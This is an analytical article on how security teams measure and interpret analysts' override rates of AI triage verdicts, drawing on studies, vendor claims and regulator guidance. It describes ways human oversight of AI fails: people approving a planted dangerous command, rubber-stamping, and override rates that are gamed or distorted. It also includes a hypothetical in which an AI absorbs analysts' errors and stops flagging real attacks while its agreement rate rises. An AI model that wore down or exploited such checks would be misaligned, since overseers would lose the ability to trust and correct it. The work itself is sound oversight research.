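SOC D's analysts mostly override the verdicts that are most likely to be wrong. In SOC E, the override rate is about the same at every confidence level, and 40 of the 50 overrides are of verdicts that the AI rated almost certain. SOC E's analysts may not see the confidence level or may not believe it. The pattern in SOC D doesn't prove that its analysts check the evidence, because they could produce the same pattern by looking only at the confidence level.

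Neither SOC follows the cost-based rule. With a threshold of 9%, analysts who knew only the AI's confidence should reopen all 200 verdicts in the lower two rows. Their override rate would be 20%, although only 3.8% of the verdicts were wrong. A high override rate can therefore be a sensible response to a calibrated model when missed attacks would do serious damage.

In the university SOC, too, analysts deleted the recommended action more often when the AI's verdict was "uncertain" (60% of drafts) than when it was "malicious" (33%). Banstola and colleagues found that the analysts also removed the AI's expressions of doubt from 26 of the 108 reports before filing them. A SOC that wants such a table must therefore store the AI's original output.

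The AI's wording can also affect how confident it seems. In a simulated SOC, Malamas and Koutras found that participants were more likely to accept recommendations phrased assertively than cautiously, even when the quality of the alerts was the same. Some mentioned the system's tone when explaining their decisions. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study responded to a more useful signal, how much the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%.

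### Measures that use the analyst's first judgement

If a team knows which of the AI's verdicts were correct, it can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong verdicts that analysts accepted (1 − d), and under-reliance as the share of correct verdicts that they rejected (f). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found the first measure in 13 studies and the second in eight. Both are more informative than overall agreement, which counts accepted verdicts together whether they were correct or wrong.

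These measures still can't show whether the AI influenced the analyst. As *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out, a person who appears to follow correct advice may have reached the same answer independently. Likewise, an analyst who accepts a wrong benign verdict may have trusted the AI too much, or may already have thought the alert was harmless. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures appropriate reliance only when the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

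Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures based on such cases. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions:

RAIR = ΣCAIR ÷ ΣCA

RSR = ΣCSR ÷ ΣIA

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept a useful correction. It is the number of cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer (CAIR) divided by the number in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right (CA). Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people resist bad advice. It is the number of cases in which the person kept their right answer (CSR) divided by the number in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong (IA). Both would be 100% for someone who relied on the AI perfectly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same formulas to study how lay people respond to an AI's advice on diagnosing diseases.

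Suppose an analyst judges 100 alerts alone, then sees that the AI has labeled each one benign and makes a final decision. The AI is wrong about 20 of them.

| AI's benign verdict | Analyst's first judgement | Alerts | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Benign | 60 | Benign on all 60 |
| Correct | Malicious | 20 | Benign on 15, malicious on 5 |
| Wrong | Malicious | 12 | Malicious on 9, benign on 3 |
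| Wrong | Benign | 8 | Benign on all 8 |

RAIR is 15 ÷ 20 and RSR is 9 ÷ 12, so both are 75%. The override rate is 14%, because the analyst's final decision was "malicious" on 14 alerts. The analyst missed 11 of the 20 attacks, so over-reliance is 55%. But the AI changed the analyst's mind about only three of those 11, because the analyst had already judged the other eight harmless.

An ordinary ticket records only the AI's verdict and the final decision, so the SOC can't use it to tell those three attacks from the other eight. To calculate RAIR and RSR, the SOC must record the analyst's judgement before showing the AI's verdict. The analyst then has to triage the alert without the AI's help, which removes much of the time saved. The analyst may also be less willing to change an answer after committing to it. The measures are therefore better suited to a test on a sample of alerts than to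 everyday work.

An override rate can mislead even when a study records each person's first judgement, if the calculation ignores it. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and call this algorithm aversion. They counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it appears to include rounds where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. In those rounds, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice, so the two rates are probably weak evidence of aversion.

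The same denominator also understates how often people followed wrong advice. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all these trials, but only about half of them contained wrong advice. For those trials alone, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the public followed the wrong advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

If analysts don't record a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, a randomly assigned control group can partly replace it. In Microsoft's phishing trial, 83% of analysts without the AI recognised the attacks that the AI had wrongly marked benign, compared with 54% of those who saw its verdicts. Assuming a wrong verdict never helped anyone recognise an attack, about 65% of the analysts who would have caught the attack without the AI still caught it (54 ÷ 83), which is a rough equivalent of RSR. Correct verdicts reduced false alarms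 from 35% to 14%, removing about 60% of these mistakes, which is a rough equivalent of RAIR.

### Did the verdict make analysts less able to recognise attacks?

Signal detection theory separates two reasons someone might miss an attack. The person may be unable to tell attacks from harmless emails, or may be able to but demand strong evidence before calling an email malicious.

The theory assumes that each email gives the analyst an impression of how suspicious it is. Attacks seem more suspicious on average, but some harmless emails seem more suspicious than some attacks. In the standard version, the impressions from each kind of email follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It is different from the catch rate, d. A d′ of zero means that the analyst can't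 tell attacks from harmless emails.

The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion above which the analyst calls an email "malicious". It is zero at the midpoint between the two curves. An analyst with a negative criterion leans towards "malicious", and one with a positive criterion leans towards "benign".

Both can be calculated from the share of attacks that analysts call malicious (H) and the share of harmless emails that they call malicious (F):

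d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For emails with benign verdicts, H is the catch rate and F is the mistaken override rate. Bono does not report a signal detection analysis, but his published percentages give these results:

| | H | F | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
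| Verdict shown | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Verdict not shown | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |

Sensitivity was about the same in both groups, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The criterion changed much more, from a slight preference for "malicious" to a clear preference for "benign". If the analysts who saw the verdicts had kept their false alarm rate of 14% but had the control group's sensitivity, they would still have missed about 40% of the attacks. The change in criterion therefore accounts for most of the increase in misses from 17% to 46%.

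The trial's scoring rewarded a shift in this direction. Few emails with benign verdicts were attacks, so the best criterion for them was about 1.3, compared with zero for the control group's queue. Analysts who saw the verdicts moved only part of the way toward 1.3. They may have shifted because they trusted the agent, or because they used what the instructions told them about its accuracy.

These figures describe groups, and pooled data can make people look less sensitive than they are. For example, if two analysts each have a d′ of 2.0, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other +1, their average hit rate is 74% and their average false alarm rate is 26%, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.3. If seeing the verdicts made analysts' criteria vary more, the pooled sensitivity could have fallen even though no individual's did.

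Pooling can also hide a few analysts who accepted everything. Suppose 35% of the analysts accepted every benign verdict without looking, and the rest worked exactly like the control group. Together they would have caught 54% of the attacks, as the real group did, but raised false alarms on 23% of the harmless emails, compared with the real group's 14%. Blanket acceptance by some analysts therefore doesn't fully explain the result, though it could have contributed.

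We can't calculate each analyst's sensitivity from the trial, because each analyst saw only one wrong benign verdict and so had a catch rate of either 0% or 100%. The groups saw the emails in different orders, which could also have raised the criterion.

### When analysts reverse their own judgement

Some studies use "reversal" for something other than an override. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to judge 16 simulated alerts with an AI's recommendations. Each participant saw four alerts with each of four explanation styles. The counterfactual style described what would have changed the recommendation, such as a source address not on a list of known threats. The hybrid style showed the AI's confidence and let participants open a written reason.

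| Explanation | Correct decisions | Reversal rate | Trust score (out of 100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 12% | 54.2 | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reason | 71% | 18% | 62.7 | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 19% | 71.4 | 21.2 seconds |
| Hybrid | 82% | 23% | 77.9 | 19.1 seconds |

A reversal here means that a participant changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. Someone who first disagreed with the AI and then accepted its recommendation made a reversal, although a SOC would record the decision as agreement. Participants who disagreed throughout overrode the AI without making a reversal. A manager who read the 23% as an override rate might conclude that the hybrid explanation caused the most distrust, when participants gave it the highest trust score.

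Rajhans describes the hybrid reversals as justified, but the published rate counts every change of mind, whether it led to a right answer or a wrong one. The trust score, which the study calls "trust calibration", comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system. Since the study doesn't compare those answers with how often the AI was right, it can't show that the trust was calibrated. The sample was also small, with 96 decisions for each style, so reversal rates of 12% and 23% represent about 12 and 22 changes of mind.

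### Evidence that is easy to check

Analysts may use an AI more because they trust it more or because its work has become easier to check. In the university SOC, analysts at first hardly used the AI companion. It reported its search results correctly, but only as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the companion attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. A separate tool produced the screenshots, so the companion's language model could not make them up, as it could a written search result.

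Analysts used the companion on only three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on 105 in the two months after it. They kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of those later reports. The median similarity between the AI's draft and the final report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but Banstola and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive because there were only three earlier tickets. Over the last four weeks of recorded use, analysts ran nearly 48% of the SOC's tickets through the companion. The researchers had also introduced a new report layout at about the start of that period, so this level of use can't be attributed to the screenshots alone.

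With the screenshots, analysts didn't have to trust the model's account of its searches as much. Without repeating a search, they could see that a reputation service had flagged an address. But a screenshot doesn't prove that the AI drew the right conclusion from the page, and analysts still disagreed with many of its verdicts.

### How checking changes with experience

People with more AI experience don't always rely on it more. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show how any one person's reliance develops.

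An analyst's early experience with a tool may have a lasting effect on how often they override it. Malamas and Koutras found that participants who noticed an early error often kept checking and overriding the AI after its performance improved, while those whose early experience was good moved towards accepting its output almost automatically. If this happens in a SOC, two analysts using the same current model could have very different override rates because of how the tool performed in their first week. However, Malamas and Koutras don't report the number of participants or exact rates. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear why only some participants encountered early errors.

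Programmers who use AI coding agents provide much larger samples, although their work differs from alert triage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and can ask for permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The same people are using the same AI, so their general trust in it can't explain the difference. A plan is probably easier to object to than one command among hundreds, and rejecting it may only mean that the user wants a change.

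An approval rate of 97% could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less at stake than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check. The results still suggest that people may check less as routine approvals accumulate.

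Users can also change when they check an AI's work. Blockchain News, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, states that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual instead of checking each step.

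The headline attributes the change to trust, but the study's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also offers a simpler explanation: Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, so some users may just have changed a setting to suit how they like to work. People who disliked the agent are also less likely to have reached 750 sessions. Whatever the reason, a rejection rate based only on permission requests would leave out the interruptions. A SOC would make the same mistake if it counted only the reversals made during the first review when its experienced analysts no longer reviewed every benign verdict and instead reopened suspicious cases later.

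## How can the rate be manipulated or distorted?

An override rate can change without any change in the AI's accuracy or the analysts' skill. Managers, vendors or analysts sometimes manipulate it to make it look better. It can also be distorted unintentionally, for example when accepting a verdict takes one click and rejecting it takes ten minutes. Attackers can also try to get the AI to return benign verdicts, which lower the rate if analysts accept them.

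### Feedback from satisfied users

Semgrep, which makes tools that scan code for vulnerabilities, found a large distortion in its own figures. Its AI assistant labels each of the scanner's findings as a likely true positive (a vulnerability worth fixing) or a likely false positive. This decision is similar to triaging a SOC alert, although a SOC alert concerns a possible attack rather than a weakness in code.

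Semgrep launched this feature in 2023 and asked users whether they agreed with the verdicts, according to *How we built an AppSec AI that security researchers agree with* (2025). Users agreed in over 90% of the feedback. The company was wary of this figure because it had received little feedback and users had to type a special command to give it. It suspected that people who got a disappointing verdict might move on without commenting.

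Its security researchers then labelled more than 2,000 findings themselves and wrote down their reasons. The AI agreed with them on only about 55%. It was much better at recognising real vulnerabilities than at dismissing false positives, and it remained so after the company had tried other models, rewritten the instructions and added more context:

| | Agreement on real vulnerabilities | Agreement on false positives | Agreement on all findings |
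|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 91% | 25% | about 55% |
| Later version | 96% | 41% | about 66% (calculated) |

The last figure depends on the mix of findings staying the same. The first row implies that about 45% of the findings were real. With that mix, the later version would agree with the researchers on about two-thirds of the findings.

Self-selection, which the company suspects, could inflate the agreement rate. Suppose the AI gives 10,000 verdicts and 5,500 are right. If users comment on 3% of the right verdicts and 0.4% of the wrong ones, the company receives 165 favourable comments and 18 unfavourable ones, which is 90% agreement. For this to happen, satisfied users would have to be about seven times as likely to comment as dissatisfied ones.

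A SOC's override rate can be even more misleading, because it usually counts an analyst's failure to respond as agreement. If the 18 unfavourable comments were the only overrides among those 10,000 verdicts, R would be 0.18% for an AI that was wrong 45% of the time.

Self-selection may not explain the whole gap. Users had already seen the AI's verdict when they judged it, so automation bias could have made them more likely to agree. The findings they reviewed may also have been easier than the researchers' set. Semgrep doesn't report a test that separates these explanations.

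### Different measures with the same value

The headline figure of 96% covers only real vulnerabilities. A customer who wants to hide false positives from programmers needs to know how often a false-positive verdict is right, and that also depends on what share of the findings are real.

Take 1,000 findings, half of them real. The AI correctly dismisses 41% of the 500 false positives, which is 205, and wrongly dismisses 4% of the 500 real vulnerabilities, which is 20. Of its 225 false-positive verdicts, 91% are right. The same calculation with other mixes gives:

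| Share of findings that are real | Correct false-positive verdicts per 1,000 findings | Wrong ones | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 328 | 8 | 98% |
| 50% | 205 | 20 | 91% |
| 80% | 82 | 32 | 72% |

Reviewers who made no mistakes would override 2% of these verdicts in the first case and 28% in the last, although the AI is the same. Semgrep tells customers that they can quickly review the findings withheld from programmers, partly because the AI is right more than 95% of the time. But the AI labelled those findings false positives, and the 96% figure doesn't apply to findings with that label.

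Semgrep has published the same number for other measures. Its metrics documentation gives a 96% "human-agree rate" and a 96% "false positive confidence rate". *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers* (Li and Jayaram, 2025) describes a 96% agreement rate among customers who audited past decisions, and states that the rate does not come from an internal benchmark. A customer story by Anthropic, whose models Semgrep uses, gives another version.

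| Source | What 96% measures |
|---|---|
| Semgrep, January 2025 | Share of real vulnerabilities that the AI labelled as real |
| Semgrep, "human-agree rate" | Agreement in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes |
| Semgrep, "false positive confidence rate" | Share of false-positive verdicts that were right, according to its researchers |
| Li and Jayaram | Share of audited triage decisions that customers confirmed |
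| Anthropic | Researchers' agreement on the 20% of findings labelled safe to ignore (users agreed with 92%) |

Some of these may overlap; for example, the customer audits could be another description of the thumbs votes. But the documentation's footnote on how the company achieved its numbers leads to the January post, where 96% measures something else. Given the results in that post, false-positive verdicts would be right 96% of the time only if about 30% of the findings were real, whereas the first test implies 45%. Both figures can hold only if the AI or the set of findings changed.

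The thumbs buttons take less effort than typed commands, which should reduce self-selection, but voting is still voluntary. The Semgrep documentation reports 6.5 million analysed findings but not how many received a vote.

Li and Jayaram also explain why their agreement rate stays about the same when the model improves. The AI dismisses a finding only when it is confident enough, so a better model dismisses more findings at the same accuracy. This design is sensible, but the agreement rate can stay constant while the number of mistakes grows. At 96% accuracy, an AI that dismisses 200 of every 1,000 findings makes 8 mistakes, and one that dismisses 600 makes 24. Reporting the share of findings dismissed along with the rate would show this increase.

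### How other vendors define accuracy

CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its Charlotte AI triages security detections with "over 98% accuracy". A footnote defines accuracy as the share of decisions that match those of Falcon Complete, the company's team of analysts who handle customers' alerts. In a post published the same day, CrowdStrike calls this an agreement rate and says it demonstrates the AI's accuracy. How well agreement measures accuracy depends on how often the team is right.

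The announcement doesn't give separate figures for attacks and harmless detections, so readers can't tell how many attacks the AI misses. As the base-rate argument showed, an AI that called everything harmless could score just as well if attacks were rare enough. Nothing suggests Charlotte works this way, but the published figure doesn't rule it out. Li and Jayaram warn about the same problem in code scanning.

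The definition is even less clear in Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy*. Rapid7 calls the figure accuracy in the title and a "benign alert closure rate" in the text, but defines neither term. It could be the share of harmless alerts that the AI closes, the share of all alerts that it closes as harmless, or the share of its closures that were correct. An AI that closed every alert as harmless would score 100% on either of the first two. Only the third measures how often benign verdicts are correct, which is what a customer needs to know, and the post doesn't explain who checked them.

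### Overrides that look like agreement

Software can record an acceptance even when the person later does what the system advised against. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) found many such cases in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Doctors there did not have to respond to the prescribing software's warnings. If a doctor removed the order after a warning, the software logged the warning as having worked.

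Three clinicians examined the patients' records for 382 warnings, of which 200 were logged as overridden and 182 as not overridden. They counted a warning as overridden if the same patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours. By this definition, 355 of the 382 were overridden. At most 200 of those had been logged as overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 warnings logged as not overridden (85%) were overridden too.

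The override rate in the sample was 93%, compared with 52% according to the log. Park and colleagues instead compare the 93% with the 62% in their earlier study, which relied on logs alone. They acknowledge that the hospital had since switched to a different supplier of warning rules, and that the new sample contained only 20 frequently overridden warnings. Comparing the two rates within the sample avoids the problem of the supplier change. But the sample was designed to contain roughly equal numbers of logged overrides and acceptances, so neither 52% nor 93% is an estimate for the whole hospital.

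Few of these overrides, which the log misrecorded, seem to have put patients at risk. The reviewers, who did not always agree with one another, considered only 7% of the warnings clinically relevant and 92% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Doctors may have found it easier to remove an order and enter it again than to work out how to keep it.

Analysts can also lower the recorded override rate (R) by opening a new ticket instead of overriding the AI. Suppose an analyst accepts the AI's benign verdict on a login, which closes the ticket, and then opens a new one because the account still looks suspicious. The SOC investigates the account, but the log records an agreement and an unrelated case. If analysts formally override 10 of 1,000 benign verdicts and open new tickets for another 15, the recorded R is 1%, while the true rate is 2.5%.

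### When the AI learns from the analysts

The AI can use analysts' past decisions as evidence for later verdicts. Semgrep's assistant receives previous triage decisions on findings from the same rule. It can also use what Li and Jayaram call "Memories", which are short pieces of local knowledge. The system writes them from triage notes and developers' feedback, and customers approve them before use. GitHub describes a triage agent that reads the reasons people gave for dismissing earlier alerts. In one example, the agent dismissed an alert after reading a person's record of a permission check.

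Learning from analysts' notes can make the AI more accurate. For example, a note about students' Cloudflare tunnels might have spared analysts at the university SOC many uncertain verdicts. But the AI can also learn the analysts' mistakes this way.

For example, a rule that detects a remote-control program might produce 100 alerts a month, 90 from legitimate use by the IT department and 10 from an intruder. At first, the AI classifies all 100 correctly. The analysts believe that only the IT department uses the program, so they close every alert, including the 10 that the AI called malicious. They agree with the AI on 90% of the alerts. The AI then receives their decisions as context and starts calling all 100 alerts benign, so it no longer warns the analysts about the 10 attacks they were already missing. Agreement rises to 100%, while the AI's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

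In this example, the analysts stop reversing malicious verdicts, while R as defined for benign verdicts is zero throughout. A manager watching either number would see nothing wrong.

A similar problem affects tests that compare an AI with the people who trained it. CrowdStrike trained Charlotte on millions of decisions by its Falcon Complete team and measures its accuracy by how often it agrees with that team. If the team consistently misjudged one kind of attack, an AI that copied the mistake would score higher than one that corrected it. The team is experienced, so the training may well have made the AI good at triage, but the agreement rate can't reveal mistakes they share.

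In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks organisations to prevent reviewers' errors from entering the AI's future decisions. It also recommends having a way to review and overturn human decisions, in case one reviewer is unreliable.

### Changing what the rate counts

A manager can lower the override rate by choosing which verdicts to count. In a hypothetical SOC, analysts review 500 benign verdicts a month and override 40, a rate of 8%. Logins from new countries account for 100 of the verdicts and 30 of the overrides, so excluding them lowers the rate to 2.5%.

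| Change | Overrides | Verdicts reviewed | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 500 | 8% |
| Add 1,500 obviously harmless alerts from scheduled system tests | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Close all benign verdicts on foreign logins automatically | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |
| Require a long written justification, after which analysts make half as many overrides | 20 | 500 | 4% |

Adding easy alerts makes the AI look four times as good, and the only direct harm is the time analysts spend on them. Closing contested alerts automatically is more dangerous. If 12 of the 30 overrides on foreign logins had caught real attacks, the SOC would now miss those 12 attacks while reporting a lower override rate.

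The same changes can happen innocently. A SOC may connect a new log source that produces many harmless alerts, or automatically close a troublesome type of alert because its analysts are overworked. Vendors can also influence the rate through default settings, such as which verdicts the product closes without review. The rate alone doesn't reveal motive, but a dated record of rule changes would at least show whether a fall in R coincided with one.

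### Making it costly to disagree

The last row of the table shows the effect of friction, the extra work an override requires. This work often has a good purpose. Microsoft's triage agent prompts analysts for a reason when they change a classification, and the ICO expects organisations to record why reviewers overrode an AI. But if accepting a verdict takes one click and rejecting it means writing a paragraph, an analyst with a slight doubt has a reason to accept it anyway.

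Sometimes people don't know how to object. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a manager who receives a warning about an underperforming employee and sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person. The manager has never received instructions for making changes in the system, so the error may stand.

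Fear has a similar effect. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also cites research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska on Polish employment offices, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles that staff could correct. Staff were told in their handbook that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely made corrections, and the researchers attribute this partly to the warning. A manager who saw only the low correction rate might have concluded that the algorithm worked well.

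Analysts can also be blamed more easily for overriding a system than for following it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes that staff may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Reopening a harmless alert visibly wastes someone's time, but an analyst who accepts an incorrect benign verdict may never hear about the mistake.

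Setting a target for R makes all of this worse. In the earlier table, SOC A's analysts override 95 of 10,000 benign verdicts (R = 0.95%) and catch 45 of the 50 attacks that the AI marked benign. If a manager sets a target of 0.5%, the analysts can make only 50 overrides. They don't know which of their overrides are right, so they might give up 45 at random. The SOC would then meet its target, but it would catch about 24 attacks and miss 26, compared with 5 missed before.

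Even collecting override rates can discourage analysts from disagreeing with the AI. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring reviewers can have a chilling effect, depending partly on how an organisation explains and carries it out. Analysts who see their own override rate on a dashboard may reasonably assume that they are expected to change it.

### Quotas and token overrides

Analysts can also change the rate to protect themselves. If a SOC expects each analyst to close 100 alerts in an eight-hour shift, the average alert gets just under five minutes. An override that leads to a half-hour investigation takes as long as about six alerts. An analyst who is behind at the end of the shift can catch up by accepting benign verdicts without reading the evidence. This lowers R and raises the number of alerts closed, so the SOC appears to be working well on both measures.

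*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an override should not harm an employee's career when an organisation measures how many cases its staff process. A SOC could do this by excluding the time spent on overridden alerts from its productivity figures.

Analysts face the opposite pressure, to override more, when managers or auditors treat a very low rate as proof that nobody is checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build, defend and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This is persuasive over a long enough period, but a perfect analyst could easily finish a week without an override. If 0.5% of benign verdicts are wrong, an analyst who reviews 200 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no wrong verdict. With an error rate of 0.05%, the chance is about 90%.

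An analyst who expects criticism for a low override rate can make token overrides, which are reversals made to show that someone is reviewing the verdicts. An analyst who reopens two harmless alerts out of 200 and closes them again a few minutes later has an R of 1%, almost the same as SOC A's, even without reading any of the other 198. Token overrides raise f, the mistaken override rate, and leave the catch rate unchanged.

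No one knows how often analysts make token overrides on harmless alerts to raise their override rate. The full proposal in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would weaken the incentive to do so. It compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and also tests reviewers with planted errors, which token overrides would not help them catch.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Data protection regulators have considered override rates because the law treats a decision differently when a person meaningfully takes part in it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The usual examples are loans, benefits and job applications, so the rule probably doesn't cover most alert closures. But regulators, like SOC managers, need to know whether the person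 reviewing a verdict has any real influence.

Approving a decision does not by itself show that a person oversaw it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of human involvement in AI systems, argues that someone who must click "approve" on every decision but exercises no judgement is not overseeing the system. The EDPS similarly considers it equivalent to automation when people accept an output mainly because it came from a machine. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it operated on its own.

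In a March 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, calls the override rate a simple way to test whether human intervention is meaningful, but only as a starting point for further investigation. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the finished guidance that July.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator, alongside the rate at which reviewers detect errors. It also states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has deficiencies and should not be in use until its operators have dealt with the risks. An organisation could therefore worry that a low rate would suggest rubber-stamping and a high rate a defective system. Neither the checklist nor the Dutch draft gives an acceptable range, which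 at least avoids creating a target. The EDPS intends the checklist for self-assessment, not as a formal test of compliance.

A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, the time people spent and their reasons for rejecting an output. Token overrides would be easier to recognise in such a review than in a percentage.

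An average override rate can also hide decisions that nobody considered properly. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on employers' use of automated recruitment tools, describes a manager who sees candidates rated green, amber or red. The manager examines the green candidates carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked to confirm them and had been trained to review every score. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the ICO's draft guidance, adds that organisations must assess human involvement for every decision and can't rely on occasional spot checks.

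A SOC could easily have the same pattern. Suppose analysts study all 100 malicious verdicts in a week and reverse 22, but accept 900 benign verdicts after a glance. The combined override rate is 2.2%, which might satisfy an auditor looking for signs of human judgement, even though the analysts would have missed any attack among the 900 alerts that the AI called benign.

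## Which checks show what an override rate means?

To interpret an override rate, a SOC needs to know how many of the AI's wrong verdicts its analysts catch, how many of their overrides are right, and how many attacks are among the unreviewed alerts. It can estimate these with seeded errors, blind second reviews and random audits. It can also hide the AI's verdict on some alerts to measure how much seeing it changes analysts' decisions.

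### Planting known errors

The SOC measures the catch rate, d, with seeded errors. It takes alerts from known attacks, gives them benign verdicts, puts them in the ordinary queue and counts how many the analysts override.

Suppose analysts review 10,000 benign verdicts in a month and override 100, and independent investigations confirm 30 of those overrides. In the same month, the analysts catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, which the SOC leaves out of the other counts. If they also catch 60% of the AI's real errors, then

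wrong verdicts ≈ 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

missed attacks ≈ 50 − 30 = 20

The verdict error rate, e, is therefore about 0.5%. The other 70 overrides were mistakes, so f is about 0.7%. Both samples are small. A rough 95% range is 36 to 64 wrong verdicts, or 6 to 34 missed attacks.

The calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the SOC will underestimate how many attacks it misses:

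| Catch rate on real errors | Wrong verdicts | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (same as on seeded errors) | 50 | 20 |
| 40% | 75 | 45 |
| 20% | 150 | 120 |

Real errors may well be harder to catch. An AI often misses an attack because the attack looks harmless or an important log is missing, and either could mislead an analyst too.

Seeded errors can also look fake. An analyst who searches the SIEM for an invented login will find no other activity from that session and may guess that it is a test. A SOC can avoid this by replaying past attacks that the AI misjudged, with the original logs and explanation, but it may have few of these and analysts may remember them. Penetration testers can stage new attacks on real systems. This is more realistic but costs more, and only the attacks that the AI labels benign will test the analysts' catch rate. In either case, the software should reveal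 the test as soon as the analyst decides, before anyone disables an account because of it.

### Evidence from airport screening

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags, and records whether the screener notices them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

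The researchers compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test. But the screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, below their hit rate on projected images. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who detects 90% of projected images will detect 90% of real threats. If seeded alerts behave the same way, they can show which team catches more errors, but they will overstate the share of errors that every team catches.

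In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample of projected images had a visual flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws seem to have only a small effect on scores. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 screeners on 600 projected images and found that threats badly aligned with the rest of the bag were easier to spot. They estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

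Scoring individuals reliably requires many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year, and the number rose as screeners improved and their scores bunched together near the top. An analyst who reviews 200 benign verdicts a week, 1% of them seeded errors, would need about a year to see 100 seeded errors, so most SOCs should use them to assess teams rather than individuals.

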